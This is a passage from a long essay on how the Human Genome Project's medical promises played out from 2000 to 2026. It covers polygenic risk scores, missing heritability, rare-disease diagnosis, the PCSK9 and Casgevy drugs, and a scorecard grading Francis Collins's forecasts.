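The obvious remedy was to combine many variants into a polygenic score, which adds up their small effects to estimate a person's risk. Paynter, Chasman and colleagues tested one for heart disease in *Association Between a Literature-Based Genetic Risk Score and Cardiovascular Events in Women* (2010). They took 101 variants that earlier studies had linked to heart disease, stroke, or risk factors such as cholesterol, blood pressure and diabetes. Then they counted how many risk versions each of 19,313 healthy white American women carried. A long-term health study followed the women for a median of 12.3 years. In that time, 777 of them had a heart attack or stroke, needed a procedure to reopen an artery, or died of cardiovascular disease.

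The third of women with the lowest genetic scores had a 3 percent risk over ten years, and the third with the highest scores had a 3.7 percent risk. Given one woman who fell ill and one who didn't, the score alone would rank them correctly about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The standard risk factors, such as age, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol, ranked them correctly 79 percent of the time, and adding the genetic score made no difference.

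In these women, 72 of the 101 variants showed the published association, usually with a trait such as cholesterol. But a doctor can measure cholesterol directly, and the blood test reflects the effects of diet as well as genes. Family history was also more useful than the score. Women with a parent who had a heart attack before 60 had a 57 percent higher risk than other women, even after Paynter and colleagues adjusted for the standard risk factors.

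John, the young man in Collins's imagined 2010 clinic visit, had genes that gave him 2.5 times the average risk of coronary artery disease. In the study published that year, the third of women with the highest genetic scores had about 1.2 times the risk of the third with the lowest. The comparison is a bit harsh, since John was an invented extreme case and the score was crude. It left out rare variants and weighted the others equally, because researchers did not yet have reliable estimates of their individual effects. Still, the score was a fair test of what a clinic could have offered in 2010.

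### The missing heritability

Height shows how much the early scores left out. It is easy to measure, so researchers can combine data from many people. Twin studies put its heritability at around 80 percent. *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* reports that the first three association studies, with more than 50,000 people in total, found 54 regions that together explained only about 5 percent of the differences in height. A 2010 study of over 180,000 people raised that to about 10 percent, according to *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face* (2025). Geneticists called the gap between these figures and 80 percent the "missing heritability."

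The same gap existed for disease. A sibling of someone with type 2 diabetes has about three times the usual risk, but the strongest diabetes variant in the British study would by itself raise a sibling's risk by only 3 percent.

One possible explanation was that the missing variants were common but too weak for the studies to detect. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo et al., 2022) confirmed that this was a large part of the answer. The study combined data on 5.4 million people from 281 studies and found 12,111 variants, which together explain about 40 percent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry. If they all contributed equally to that variation, one copy of a typical common variant would add about half a millimeter.

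| | People | Found | Share of height differences explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three studies | over 50,000 | 54 regions | about 5% |
| 2010 study | over 180,000 | 180 regions | about 10% |
| Yengo and colleagues, 2022 | 5.4 million | 12,111 variants | about 40% |
| Twin studies | | | about 80% |

The 2022 map is nearly complete for common variants in people of European ancestry, who made up about three quarters of the sample. In other populations the same variants explain only 10 to 20 percent of the differences, mainly because the variants on the chips predict nearby variants less reliably there and some variants differ in frequency.

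Rare variants, which the chips mostly missed, account for some of the remainder. Wainschtein, Yengo and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, used the whole genomes of 347,630 people in Britain to study 34 traits and diseases. On average, the DNA data captured about 88 percent of the heritability estimated by comparing relatives. Common variants contributed 68 percentage points of that and rare ones 20. The method estimates the variants' combined contribution without identifying which ones are responsible, so nobody can yet use the whole 88 percent to predict traits or diseases.

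The remaining dispute is whether the older family estimates were right. For height, whole-genome data give a heritability of about 70 percent, close to the twin figure. For body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height, they give about 30 percent and twin studies about 70, according to *On the modelling of variance components in classical twin studies* (2025). That paper suggests that genes may act in combinations that the DNA method does not count. Family studies may instead attribute to genes some of the similarity that comes from shared surroundings. The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* favors this explanation, and puts average heritability across many traits at only about 30 percent by three recent methods. Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* reports that both camps think the 2025 study settled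 the argument but disagree about who won. If the lower estimates are right, some of the missing heritability never existed, and DNA can predict less about common diseases, even in principle, than geneticists assumed in 2000.

### Polygenic scores in 2025 and 2026

Height is now close to a best case for predicting a trait from DNA. A score built from about a million common variants explains 45 percent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry. Within each sex, heights typically differ from the average by six or seven centimeters, and predictions from the score are still typically off by about five.

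Diseases are harder to predict. *Mapping the heritability of disease* (2026), a study of the Danish population, found that common variants account for an average of 19 percent of the differences in risk for the neurological disorders it examined, and 11 percent for the psychiatric ones. A score made from common variants cannot explain more than that, however many people researchers study. Scores typically leave out rare variants, as *Distinct genetic architecture in the tails of complex traits* (2026) notes, and some of those have large effects on the few people who carry them.

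Genetic risk scores for heart disease have improved since 2010. *Risk prediction for coronary heart disease by a genetic risk score* (2020), a German study, found that people who scored one standard deviation above average, higher than about 84 percent of the population, had an 18 percent higher risk than people with an average score. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for standard risk factors and calcium in the arteries. But the result came mostly from men, and the effect in women was too small to distinguish from chance.

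A shift of that size can matter to someone close to a treatment threshold, though most people are not that close. *Corrigendum* (2015), a correction to a paper on heart-risk calculators, includes a sample patient report in which the ten-year risk is 5.5 percent by the usual factors and 7.6 percent once a 90-variant score is included. The score moves this patient above the report's cutoff of 7.5 percent, the level at which American guidelines of the time recommended considering a cholesterol-lowering drug.

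The best recent evidence for clinical use comes from prostate cancer. In BARCODE1, a British trial published in 2025, researchers calculated genetic risk scores for 6,393 men aged 55 to 69 and offered scans and biopsies to roughly the top tenth. Of the 468 who accepted, 187 had cancer, and 103 of those had cancer serious enough that doctors might treat it. The usual British tests would have missed most of those 103. But the trial did not biopsy a comparison group of men with ordinary scores, and doctors who biopsy enough men of that age will always find many cancers. The trial also can't show whether fewer men die. Such scores may be useful for deciding whom to screen, a more modest use than predicting which diseases each patient will get.

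### From a variant to a drug target

Poor prediction would matter less if each variant led to a treatment, and even a variant with a small effect can lead to an effective drug. Two of the genes behind the British diabetes results, PPARG and KCNJ11, make proteins that widely used diabetes drugs already target. The variants in these genes raise the odds of diabetes by only about 20 percent, but a drug can change a protein's activity much more than a common variant does. The small effects therefore limited the value of John's test results much more than they limited drug development.

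Drug developers needed to know which gene was involved in a disease, but an association study identifies only a region of DNA. More than 80 percent of the associations lie outside the parts of genes that encode proteins. These variants presumably affect when and how strongly some gene is active, and that gene may not be the nearest one. Neighboring variants are also inherited together in blocks, which let researchers test 500,000 variants instead of sequencing whole genomes but means they can't easily tell which variant in a block is responsible. In 2007, the strongest signal for heart disease was spread over more than 100,000 bases of chromosome 9. The region contained two genes that help control cell division, and a third gene lay nearby, but the variant with the strongest signal was some distance from the first two. The researchers couldn't tell which of the genes mattered, if any.

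The location of a variant can mislead researchers about which genes it affects, as happened with one in the FTO gene. The British study linked this variant to type 2 diabetes, and follow-up work showed that it acts by making people fatter. FTO looked like an obvious target for an obesity drug. In 2014 and 2015, however, laboratory experiments indicated that the variant changes the activity of two other genes, IRX3 and IRX5, which lie hundreds of thousands of bases away. One team's evidence suggested that it does this in the brain, and another's that it does so in the cells that develop into fat cells. A company developing a drug needs to know the tissue as well as the gene, because a drug that works in fat may never reach the brain.

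Researchers also had to work out whether a drug should boost a gene's protein or block it. The gene SLC30A8 makes a protein that carries zinc into the compartments where the pancreas stores insulin. A common variant of the gene raises the risk of diabetes, and early laboratory work suggested that this version of the protein works less well, so boosting the protein seemed sensible. But in 2014 researchers who had studied about 150,000 people reported that those with one broken copy of the gene had about a 65 percent lower risk of diabetes, which meant that a drug that boosted the protein might have made patients worse.

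All this must happen before a company can start looking for a molecule that works safely, and then test it in patients. Even the first step has been slow. According to *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* (2026), researchers still have not identified the responsible variant and gene in most of the regions that association studies have found.

Treatments were scarce even for single-gene diseases, for which researchers usually know the gene and often the direction of its effect. One of Collins's slides from 2013 charts the thousands of disorders whose molecular cause was known by then and marks 250 as having a therapy. Steve Jones had warned about this in 2000. Some important drugs did follow from genetic discoveries, mostly after 2012.

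### The tenth anniversary

By the spring of 2010, the association studies had found hundreds of variants, the test in women had just failed, and the tenth anniversary of the White House ceremony was approaching. An editorial in *Nature* listed advances, including powerful drugs for some cancers and tests that predict how patients will respond to more than a dozen drugs. But it concluded that the project had "not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals" (quoted in Duncan 2010, *The great DNA letdown*, *Fortune*).

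Duncan was harsher. Celera, Millennium Pharmaceuticals, Human Genome Sciences and deCODE Genetics had raised billions of dollars around the time of the announcement, but most of the companies and projects devoted purely to genomics had since gone bankrupt, been sold or changed direction. The testing company 23andMe had only 35,000 customers despite lavish publicity. Duncan also suggested that the enthusiasm for genes might have crowded out better ideas, since American approvals of new drugs had fallen from 53 in 1996 to 25 in 2009. That decline is weak evidence, because regulators in 1996 were still clearing a backlog of applications, and most of the drugs approved in 2009 were already in development before the draft sequence existed.

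In June the *New York Times* ran a front-page article by Nicholas Wade, "A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures." Wade cited the study by Paynter and her colleagues as evidence that the genome had so far been of limited use to medicine. He also quoted Harold Varmus, a Nobel laureate who was about to take over the National Cancer Institute, as saying, "Genomics is a way to do science, not medicine." Varmus had been director of NIH for much of the 1990s, while it was paying for the project. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* he wrote that only a handful of major changes had reached routine practice, including gene-specific treatments for a few cancers, new therapies for a few single-gene diseases, and some strong markers of disease risk and drug response.

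Venter gave the bluntest assessment. In *Nature* he wrote that linking genetic variation to health and disease would be as hard as the challenge geneticists had faced ten years earlier. That summer he told the German magazine *Der Spiegel* that the medical benefits so far were close to zero, and that knowing a risk was raised by 1 or 3 percent was useless in the clinic. At the White House he had been far more hopeful about cancer, though he had warned then that interpreting the sequence would be slow.

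Collins, who by then ran NIH, gave an optimistic defense of the project in *A genome story*. He cited what he called the First Law of Technology, which holds that people always overestimate the short-term effects of a transformational discovery and underestimate the long-term ones. The rule may well be true of the genome, but it is a weak defense because it excuses any disappointment as long as nobody says when the long term begins. It also implies that the forecasts made in 2000 overestimated the short-term effects, and Collins had made more of those forecasts than anyone.

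He also stood by his forecasts, recalling three predictions from his 2000 slide and writing that "essentially all of that has materialized." The slide was the most modest version of his predictions, and he did not mention John. But he admitted that most of the new variants were "rather weak" and asked where the rest of the heritability lay.

In the Big Think interview that September, Collins conceded that most people had probably seen no obvious change in their medical care. But he said graduate students could not imagine how anyone had studied human biology without the sequence. He said he had listed more than two dozen clinical benefits in about ten minutes, and acknowledged that most were for relatively rare conditions. Collins and his critics largely agreed on the facts. They disagreed about whether benefits for common diseases were merely taking longer or whether the original idea of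 how genes cause those diseases had been wrong. The association studies had already answered part of that question by showing that ten genes could not explain diabetes.

Collins was still using the imagined patient in his 2013 slides, where she is called Hope and was born on the day in April 2003 when the project announced the finished sequence. In 2023 her aunt dies of heart failure at 53, and the family's doctor recommends a complete genome analysis. It shows that Hope has three times the normal risk of a heart attack, so she commits to a healthy lifestyle. In 2103 she celebrates her hundredth birthday with a night of dancing.

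## 2012 to 2026: the diagnoses and treatments that arrived

The patients who gained most from sequencing after 2012 were already ill, usually with a rare disease, unlike Collins's imagined patients, John and Hope, who were healthy and learned what might make them ill later. Doctors could find the cause of these patients' illnesses far more often than before, though they could seldom treat them. For common diseases, the clearest gain was a new class of cholesterol drugs.

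### Finding the cause of a rare disease

About 10,000 rare diseases together affect some 6 percent of people in Western countries. Many have a single genetic cause, so doctors who read a patient's whole genome have a fair chance of finding it. In 2013 the British government launched the 100,000 Genomes Project to try this in ordinary public hospitals. *The 100,000 Genomes Pilot on Rare Disease Diagnosis in Healthcare* (Smedley, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reported on the project's pilot, which covered 4,660 people from 2,183 families. Every patient had already received the usual care without getting a genetic diagnosis.

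Any genome differs from the reference sequence at millions of places, and only one or two may matter. The researchers' software discarded variants that were common, that did not match the pattern of disease in the family, or that were unlikely to damage a protein. This typically left 292 candidates for a patient tested alone. With both parents' genomes it left 29, because the software could also rule out many variants that a healthy parent carried. The software then checked the remaining candidates against lists of genes known to cause that kind of disease, which left a median of one per family for hospital scientists to judge.

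About 25 percent of the patients got a diagnosis. The rate was 35 percent for diseases that probably had a single-gene cause, and 11 percent for those with more complex causes. For intellectual disability and some disorders of sight and hearing, it was 40 to 55 percent. The search for a diagnosis had typically taken more than six years and 68 hospital visits.

A diagnosis changed treatment much less often. Doctors rated 134 of the 533 diagnoses as immediately useful. In 59 cases the result helped people decide about having children, and in 26 it led to extra checkups for the patient or relatives. Another 13 patients became eligible for a clinical trial, and only 4 diagnoses suggested a change of medication. In one of the few dramatic cases among the rest, a ten-year-old girl in intensive care with chickenpox turned out to have a rare immune disorder, which a bone marrow transplant then cured.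 Her seven years of hospital care without a diagnosis had cost £356,571, and the transplant cost £70,000.

Later programs have had similar results. The full British program had diagnosed 20 percent of its 36,012 families when *Evaluating the performance of a clinical genome sequencing programme* appeared. A French program diagnosed 30.6 percent of 12,737 patients, according to *Short-read genome sequencing at population scale*. An August 2026 review, *From Single Cells to Diagnosis*, puts the diagnosis rate at 20 to 25 percent in routine practice and 30 to 35 percent among patients selected because researchers strongly suspected a rare disease. Much of the variation therefore depends on who gets tested, and most patients still get no diagnosis.

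Whole genomes are not always necessary, either. A Scottish study of 394 families, *Genome sequencing with gene panel-based analysis for rare inherited conditions*, reached a diagnosis rate of 23 percent, no better than exome sequencing of the child and both parents. Exome sequencing reads only the protein-coding parts of the genome, and it was cheaper and already routine by then. Better knowledge of genes also helps. When Smedley and colleagues reran their software in 2019 with newer gene lists, it picked out 377 of the 490 diagnoses that involved small DNA changes, up from 322.

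### Pregnancy, tumors and newborns

A blood test for pregnant women has reached far more people. Their blood contains fragments of DNA from the placenta, and this DNA nearly always matches the fetus's. A laboratory sequences millions of fragments, uses the reference genome to work out which chromosome each one came from, and counts the fragments from each chromosome. Chromosome 21 normally supplies about 1.3 percent of them, or 130,000 out of 10 million. A fetus with Down syndrome has three copies of that chromosome instead of two, so if a tenth of the DNA comes from the placenta, the count rises to about 136,500. Chance alone would move it by only a few hundred.

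Companies began selling the prenatal DNA test in 2011. In a 2015 study of 15,841 women, it detected all 38 cases of Down syndrome and gave 9 false positives, while the standard screening of the time detected 30 cases and gave 854 false positives. By late 2017, between 4 and 6 million women had taken the test. It is probably the most widely used medical product of cheap sequencing, and Collins did not mention it in any of his forecasts for specific dates.

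Doctors sequence tumors to look for mutations that a drug can act on. In 2002, researchers at the Sanger Institute used the human sequence to search tumors for damaged genes and found that most of the melanomas they tested had a change in a gene called BRAF. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved vemurafenib, a drug that blocks the altered protein, in 2011. Since 2017 it has also approved tests that read several hundred cancer genes at once. But most tumors have no mutation with a matching drug. The cancer researchers Haslam, Kim and Prasad estimated that about 14 percent of Americans with advanced cancer were eligible for such a drug in 2020, and that about 7 percent would respond to one.

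Newborn sequencing is mostly still research. Hospitals already test babies' blood for a few dozen treatable conditions, largely by measuring chemicals. The GUARDIAN study in New York adds sequencing to test for more conditions. Among its first 4,000 babies, 3.7 percent had a positive result, mostly for an enzyme deficiency that often does no harm if the person avoids certain drugs and foods. England's Generation Study aims to sequence 100,000 newborns and look for more than 200 conditions. Both programs face the problem Collins saw with hemochromatosis in 1999, that some people with a harmful variant never fall ill.

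### PCSK9: from French families to a cholesterol drug

The gene PCSK9 is the best example of human genetics leading to a drug for a common disease. Liver cells have receptors that clear the blood of LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in artery walls. The PCSK9 protein makes the cells destroy those receptors, so a person with too much of the protein has high cholesterol.

In 2003 a laboratory that studied a family of enzymes reported the sequence of a new member, PCSK9. The liver made a lot of it, and its gene lay in a part of chromosome 1 already linked to inherited high cholesterol, according to *The PCSK9 discovery, an inactive protease with varied functions*. The laboratory and its partners then found mutations that made PCSK9 overactive in French families who had the condition but no fault in either of the two genes known to cause it. A year later, experiments showed that mice with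 extra PCSK9 had fewer LDL receptors and more cholesterol, as *A narrative review of PCSK9 inhibitors* recounts.

In 2005 Helen Hobbs and her colleagues in Dallas found the reverse, people with a broken copy of the gene and unusually low cholesterol. They reported the next year that Black Americans with a broken copy had 28 percent less LDL cholesterol than others and 88 percent less coronary heart disease over 15 years. One healthy woman with no working copy had an LDL level of 14 milligrams per deciliter, while levels above 100 are common. Drug developers therefore knew to block the protein and had reason to think blocking it was safe.

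Other researchers worked out the protein's three-dimensional structure in 2007. Two antibodies that block the protein, alirocumab and evolocumab, reached the market in 2015, according to *Biological and Biosimilar Medicines in Contemporary Pharmacotherapy for Metabolic Syndrome*. That was 12 years after the finding in the French families and 10 years after the discovery of the protective variants.

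The drugs cut LDL cholesterol by about 60 percent. In people already taking statins, the standard cholesterol drugs, they lower the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events by 15 percent, or about 1.5 percentage points, according to *The discovery of PCSK9 as a pivotal point*. To prevent one event, doctors would have to treat 60 to 70 such patients for two to three years, the length of the trials. The people in Hobbs's study did much better, probably because their cholesterol had been low since birth.

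Both drugs cost more than $14,000 a year at first. Many insurers refused to pay, and by 2019 the makers had cut the American list prices by about 60 percent. Evolocumab alone had sales of $2.2 billion in 2024, which would cover a year's treatment for more than 300,000 people at its list price of just under $7,000. The true number is higher because most buyers get discounts.

### BCL11A: from an association study to Casgevy

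In 2000 Steve Jones used sickle cell disease as his main example of a genetic discovery that had not led to a treatment. A treatment aimed at the disease's biology eventually arrived, but it did not change the faulty gene.

Babies with sickle cell disease are well for their first months because they still make fetal hemoglobin, which contains no beta-globin. After birth the body switches to the adult form. Some people never fully switch, and if they also inherit sickle cell disease it is much milder, as *Clinical Trial Landscape of Gene-Edited Autologous Hematopoietic Stem Cells* describes. Doctors had therefore known for decades what a treatment should do, but nobody knew which gene controlled the switch. Researchers found it through association studies and then spent 15 years turning the finding into a treatment:

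- **Late 2007 and 2008:** Two association studies linked the amount of fetal hemoglobin in people's blood to variants in a gene called BCL11A. One of them tested 4,305 Sardinians, according to *The Molecular Pathology of Non-Malignant Haematological Disease*. Researchers knew the gene from work on immune cells and the brain, but had not connected it with hemoglobin (*The genetics of human hematopoiesis and its disruption in disease*).
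- **December 2008:** Researchers reduced the activity of BCL11A in the cells that develop into human red blood cells. The cells made more fetal hemoglobin.
- **2011:** Researchers switched off BCL11A in the blood-forming cells of mice with sickle cell disease, which reversed the damage. *Curing Sickle Cell Disease by Allogeneic Hematopoietic Stem Cell (HSC) Transplantation* treats this as further proof that the gene was a good drug target.
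- **2012:** Biochemists who studied how bacteria defend themselves against viruses turned that defense into CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place.
- **2013:** Researchers showed that the variants lie in a stretch of DNA that turns up BCL11A only in developing red blood cells. A cut there would leave the gene working in the brain and the immune system.
- **2019:** Doctors treated the first patients. In the same year, *Gene Therapy of Beta Hemoglobinopathies* notes, Wu and colleagues showed in detail how cutting this stretch lowers BCL11A and raises fetal hemoglobin.
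- **November and December 2023:** British and then American regulators approved the treatment, called Casgevy.

Approval came a little under 16 years after the Sardinian study was published in early 2008. That starting point was an association study of the kind that had disappointed so many people in 2010.

The treatment is grueling. Doctors collect blood-forming stem cells from the patient, and the manufacturer, Vertex Pharmaceuticals, cuts the BCL11A control region in those cells. The patient then has chemotherapy to clear the old marrow before doctors return the edited cells. *CRISPR Technology*, a November 2026 review, calls the results remarkable and lasting. In the trial behind the American approval, 29 of 31 patients with sickle cell disease went at least a year without a severe pain crisis.

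Few people have had the treatment, though about 100,000 Americans have sickle cell disease. BioPharma Dive reports that 109 patients began the process in 2024 and 301 in 2025. The process can take nearly a year, and only 64 patients received their edited cells in 2025, 30 of them in the last three months. Some eligible patients don't want the treatment because the chemotherapy it requires can be debilitating and cause infertility.

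Casgevy costs about $2.2 million. *CRISPR*, a review for anesthetists, puts the lifetime cost of ordinary care for sickle cell disease at $1.6 to $1.7 million, so the price is less extreme than it sounds if the effect lasts for life, but nobody can know that yet. In a letter of July 1, 2026, the FDA (2026) extended the approval to children aged 2 to 11 and required Vertex to follow 400 patients for 15 years each. The company must look for cancers and unintended cuts in the genome, and the study will run until the end of 2045.

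### KJ Muldoon and the newest treatments

KJ Muldoon was born in 2024 with CPS1 deficiency, a disease that affects roughly one baby in a million. People with the disease can't clear the ammonia made when the body breaks down protein, and the ammonia can damage the brain. In a presentation to European regulators, his doctors, Musunuru and Ahrens-Nicklas, explained that rapid genome sequencing had found two damaging changes in his CPS1 gene. Each introduced a premature stop signal, so his cells could not make the full CPS1 protein.

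KJ's doctors designed a treatment for one of the two changes. They used a base editor, a relative of CRISPR that rewrites a single base without cutting through both strands of the DNA. The instructions for making the editor traveled to his liver in tiny fat particles. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) says the team designed and manufactured the treatment within six months. KJ had his first dose in late February 2025 and two more in March and April. He could then eat more protein with less medication, and he went home that June.

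KJ had gone from the 9th percentile for weight to the 40th, but Musunuru told The Pennsylvania Gazette of the editing, "We don't actually know how well it worked in his body." Measuring that directly would have required a liver biopsy, which was too risky for a sick infant. Musunuru told reporters that the treatment cost not far from what a liver transplant does, which is more than $800,000. Companies supplied some of the work free or at reduced prices, so the real cost is uncertain.

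Scientific American's *In World First, Baby Receives Personalized CRISPR Gene-Editing Treatment* questioned whether doctors could use such treatments widely. Regulation is one obstacle, since a company can't run a normal trial for a disease with one patient. In February 2026 the FDA set out a "plausible mechanism" framework that lets it judge a treatment partly on whether it corrects the disease's known cause. CHOP says KJ's doctors are now developing personalized treatments for other babies with severe disorders of ammonia clearance.

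Pills for cystic fibrosis have done more for people with a single-gene disease than any other drugs. The first one to act on the faulty protein came in 2012, 23 years after researchers discovered the gene. Trikafta, which works for about 90 percent of patients, followed in 2019. Chemists found these drugs by testing hundreds of thousands of compounds on cells. The drugs cost more than $300,000 a year and reach tens of thousands of people. BioPharma Dive reports that they brought in just over $10 billion of Vertex's $12 billion revenue in 2025, compared with $116 million for Casgevy.

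The newest gene treatments have had mixed results. BioPharma Dive's news collection *Gene Therapy* reports that the FDA approved Regeneron's treatment for an inherited form of hearing loss and that a CRISPR drug for a rare swelling disorder succeeded in a late-stage trial. But the first CRISPR treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy in humans had only a limited effect, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Duchenne-Muskeldystrophie* (2026). *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026) reported that a Chinese medical university was investigating the death of a young girl in one such trial.

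### Does genetic evidence improve the odds?

PCSK9 and BCL11A are famous because they worked, so they are poor evidence of how often a genetic finding leads to a drug. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, tried to measure the benefit of genetic evidence across the whole industry. A commercial database supplied 29,476 combinations of a drug target and a disease that companies had worked on since 2000, and genetic databases supplied 81,939 links between a gene and a trait. They counted a combination as having genetic support if a link involved the same gene and the same or a very similar disease. This was true of 2,166 combinations, or 7.3 percent.

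They then compared how often programs with and without support went from a first human trial to the market. If *N* programs entered trials and *X* of them reached the market, the relative success is

(*X*/*N* with support) ÷ (*X*/*N* without support).

Drug programs supported by genetic evidence were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as unsupported ones. If 10 of every 100 unsupported programs succeed, about 26 of every 100 supported ones do, and the other 74 fail. The ratio was 3.7 when the evidence came from single-gene diseases, and over 3 for blood, metabolic, respiratory and hormonal diseases. The advantage was greatest in the middle and late stages of testing, when companies find out whether a drug works in patients.

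Minikel and colleagues found that a variant's usefulness did not differ significantly with the size of its effect or the year of its discovery.

The comparison's main weakness is that researchers found most of the genetic support after the drug program had begun, so that support usually can't have guided the choice of target. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* says that about 60 percent of the drugs approved in the decade before 2022 had genetic support, but it also notes that association studies confirmed the targets of statins and older diabetes drugs only after patients were already taking them. The 60 percent figure presumably also rests on a looser definition of support, since Minikel and colleagues found support for only about 5 percent of programs in active trials.

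A backward comparison can still be informative, because a drug's success doesn't change anyone's DNA, but it can affect which gene researchers pick out in a region. Many of the gene links came from software trained on genes that scientists already accepted as causes, which may favor well-known drug targets. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* calls PCSK9 an outlier and says it remains unclear how much genetic support raises the odds of success for a company choosing a target today.

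King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, tested this more directly by asking whether genetic evidence predicted later successes. It did for single-gene diseases. They also found that genetic support more than doubled the chance of approval where the responsible gene was clear. Similarly, *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* found that trials that stopped early had 27 percent lower odds of having genetic support. The exact figure of 2.6 is harder to check because the drug database is proprietary. *ct-validation*, published in October 2026, offers open software for repeating the analysis with public data. The advantage is probably real, but its size for new programs is much less certain.

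Most genetic findings don't lead to drugs. Minikel and colleagues checked 12 targets of approved type 2 diabetes drugs for genetic support. Four were among the 19 genes that cause rare single-gene forms of diabetes. Another three were among the 862 genes from association studies and lacked that stronger evidence. So about one in five of the rare-disease genes was the target of an approved drug, compared with about one in 290 of the genes from association studies.

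For programs that started from a genetic finding, Minikel and colleagues cite an average of 13 years from the finding to the first trial and 21 years to approval. The PCSK9 and BCL11A programs were both faster. At the average pace, a finding from the British association study of 2007 would produce an approved drug in 2028, so it is too early to dismiss the association studies. But most of the programs in that average were for single-gene diseases, and drugs for common diseases could take longer.

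### What the successes owed to the genome

Imatinib, the leukemia drug that Collins liked to cite under its brand name Gleevec, was a success for genetics but owed practically nothing to the Human Genome Project. It looked like the project's first medical result because the FDA approved it in May 2001, three months after the two teams published their draft sequences. Researchers had already seen the leukemia's abnormal chromosome in 1960. In 1973 Janet Rowley showed that two chromosomes had swapped pieces, and by the mid-1980s others had identified the fused gene and its protein. Chemists at the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy made the drug in the early 1990s, and the first patient took it in June 1998.

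A fairer test than dates is to ask what would have been missing if the sequence had come ten years later. The pregnancy test would have lacked almost everything it needed, because the laboratory could not have told which chromosome the fragments came from. The PCSK9 work would have lacked much less. Family studies and an older interest in enzymes led to the gene, though the project's maps and draft sequence made the search quicker. Casgevy is in between, because the association studies depended on the sequence but the treatment also needed CRISPR, bone marrow transplantation and decades of hemoglobin research.

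| Test or treatment | Key finding | First approval or use | Years | Debt to the sequence | What else it needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imatinib | abnormal chromosome, 1960 | 2001 | 41 | almost none | cancer biology, chemistry |
| Trikafta | cystic fibrosis gene, 1989 | 2019 | 30 | small | family studies, mass testing of compounds |
| Blood test in pregnancy | fetal DNA in mothers' blood, 1997 | 2011 | 14 | large | cheap sequencing |
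| Vemurafenib | BRAF changes in melanoma, 2002 | 2011 | 9 | large | experience with drugs like imatinib |
| PCSK9 antibodies | French families, 2003 | 2015 | 12 | moderate | family studies, cholesterol research, antibodies |
| Casgevy | BCL11A association, 2008 | 2023 | 15 | moderate | CRISPR, transplantation, hemoglobin research |
| KJ Muldoon's treatment | his own two variants, 2024 | 2025 | under 1 | large for the diagnosis | base editing, fat particles to carry it |

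The labels in the fifth column are judgments, and someone could reasonably rate PCSK9 higher or lower. After 2003 nearly every laboratory that worked with human DNA used the reference sequence, including those that designed the CRISPR cuts for Casgevy and checked for unintended ones. Counting every such use would credit the project with most of modern biology. But much of the sequence's value was in saving thousands of researchers the years that Collins and his colleagues had spent hunting for a single gene, and a count limited to discoveries that began with the sequence would leave that out.

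## How the forecasts of 2000 scored, and the dispute over why

In April 2010 Collins graded the six predictions on his slide from 2000 and wrote that all of them had come true, "with some caveats." Five days later, Weiss and Buchanan (2010) reviewed the same list in *The efficacy of predicting gene prediction* and were much less impressed. The two biologists agreed that dozens of predictive tests were available but asked how accurate they were. They noted that the advice for people at risk of type 2 diabetes was still diet and exercise. They also thought it had been easy to predict that access to genetic medicine would be unequal.

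Collins was asking whether things were available. Weiss and Buchanan wanted to know whether they worked.

### The scorecard

Collins made two dated forecasts beyond those on the slide at a news conference in June 2000, according to *A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures* (Wade, 2010). He expected treatments to start appearing about five years after the genetic tests and, "perhaps in another 15 or 20 years," a "complete transformation in therapeutic medicine." Critics count the 15 or 20 years from 2000, which is the natural reading, though "another" could put the date as late as 2035.

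That November, Daniel Drell of the Department of Energy and Anne Adamson speculated in Human Genome News' *Fast Forward to 2020* (2000) about medicine in 2020. In 2021, the biotechnology magazine GEN asked experts to judge Collins's longest-range forecasts.

The grades below follow the wording of each forecast. A forecast that a test would be available counts as met if people could get the test, even if it told them little.

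| Forecast | Due | Grade | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 complete genomes, counting all species | 2020 | met early | Scientists had sequenced many thousands of species |
| A human genome for under $1,000 | 2030 | met early | The sequencing company Illumina announced it in 2014, and NHGRI's figure was $525 by 2022 |
| First genes for some of the most common illnesses | 2005 to 2007 | on time | Macular degeneration in 2005, diabetes and others by 2007 |
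| Tests for a dozen conditions, with ways to lower some of the risks | 2010 | on time | Dozens of tests were available, many of them weak |
| Wide use of embryo testing, and fierce debate about it | 2010 | on time | Both happened, but owed little to the genome project |
| A US ban on genetic discrimination | 2010 | on time | A 2008 law covers jobs and health insurance, though not life insurance |
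| Unequal access to genetic medicine | 2010 | on time | Nobody disputes it |
| Validated tests for up to a dozen common conditions | 2010 | in part | Good evidence existed for only a few, such as inherited breast and colon cancer |
| Anyone can learn which conditions they are at raised risk for | 2010 | in part | Companies sold such reports, but the variants left out most of the inherited risk |
| John's 25 tests, and drugs to suit his genes | 2010 | not met | Nobody has found common variants with effects as large as John's |
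| Many family doctors practice genetic medicine | 2010 | not met | In 2021 doctors were still uncomfortable interpreting genetic results |
| Prediction of disease and drug response in mainstream medicine | about 2011 | not met | Most patients never had such a test |
| Predictive tests for many common conditions | 2013 | in part | That November the FDA told 23andMe to stop marketing its health reports |
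| Drug-response tests standard for many drugs | 2020 | in part | A few hospitals test patients in advance |
| Everyone's genome in their medical record | 2020 | not met | Very few people's records contain one |
| Gene therapy works for a few conditions | 2010 | late | The FDA first approved one for an inherited disease in 2017 |
| Gene therapy is routine and several hundred diseases are curable | 2020 | not met | Doctors could treat a handful this way |
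| A genetic profile of every tumor, and treatment to match | 2020 | in part | About 14 percent of Americans with advanced cancer were eligible for a matching drug |
| First treatments from genome research | about 2015 | on time | Vemurafenib in 2011, PCSK9 antibodies in 2015 |
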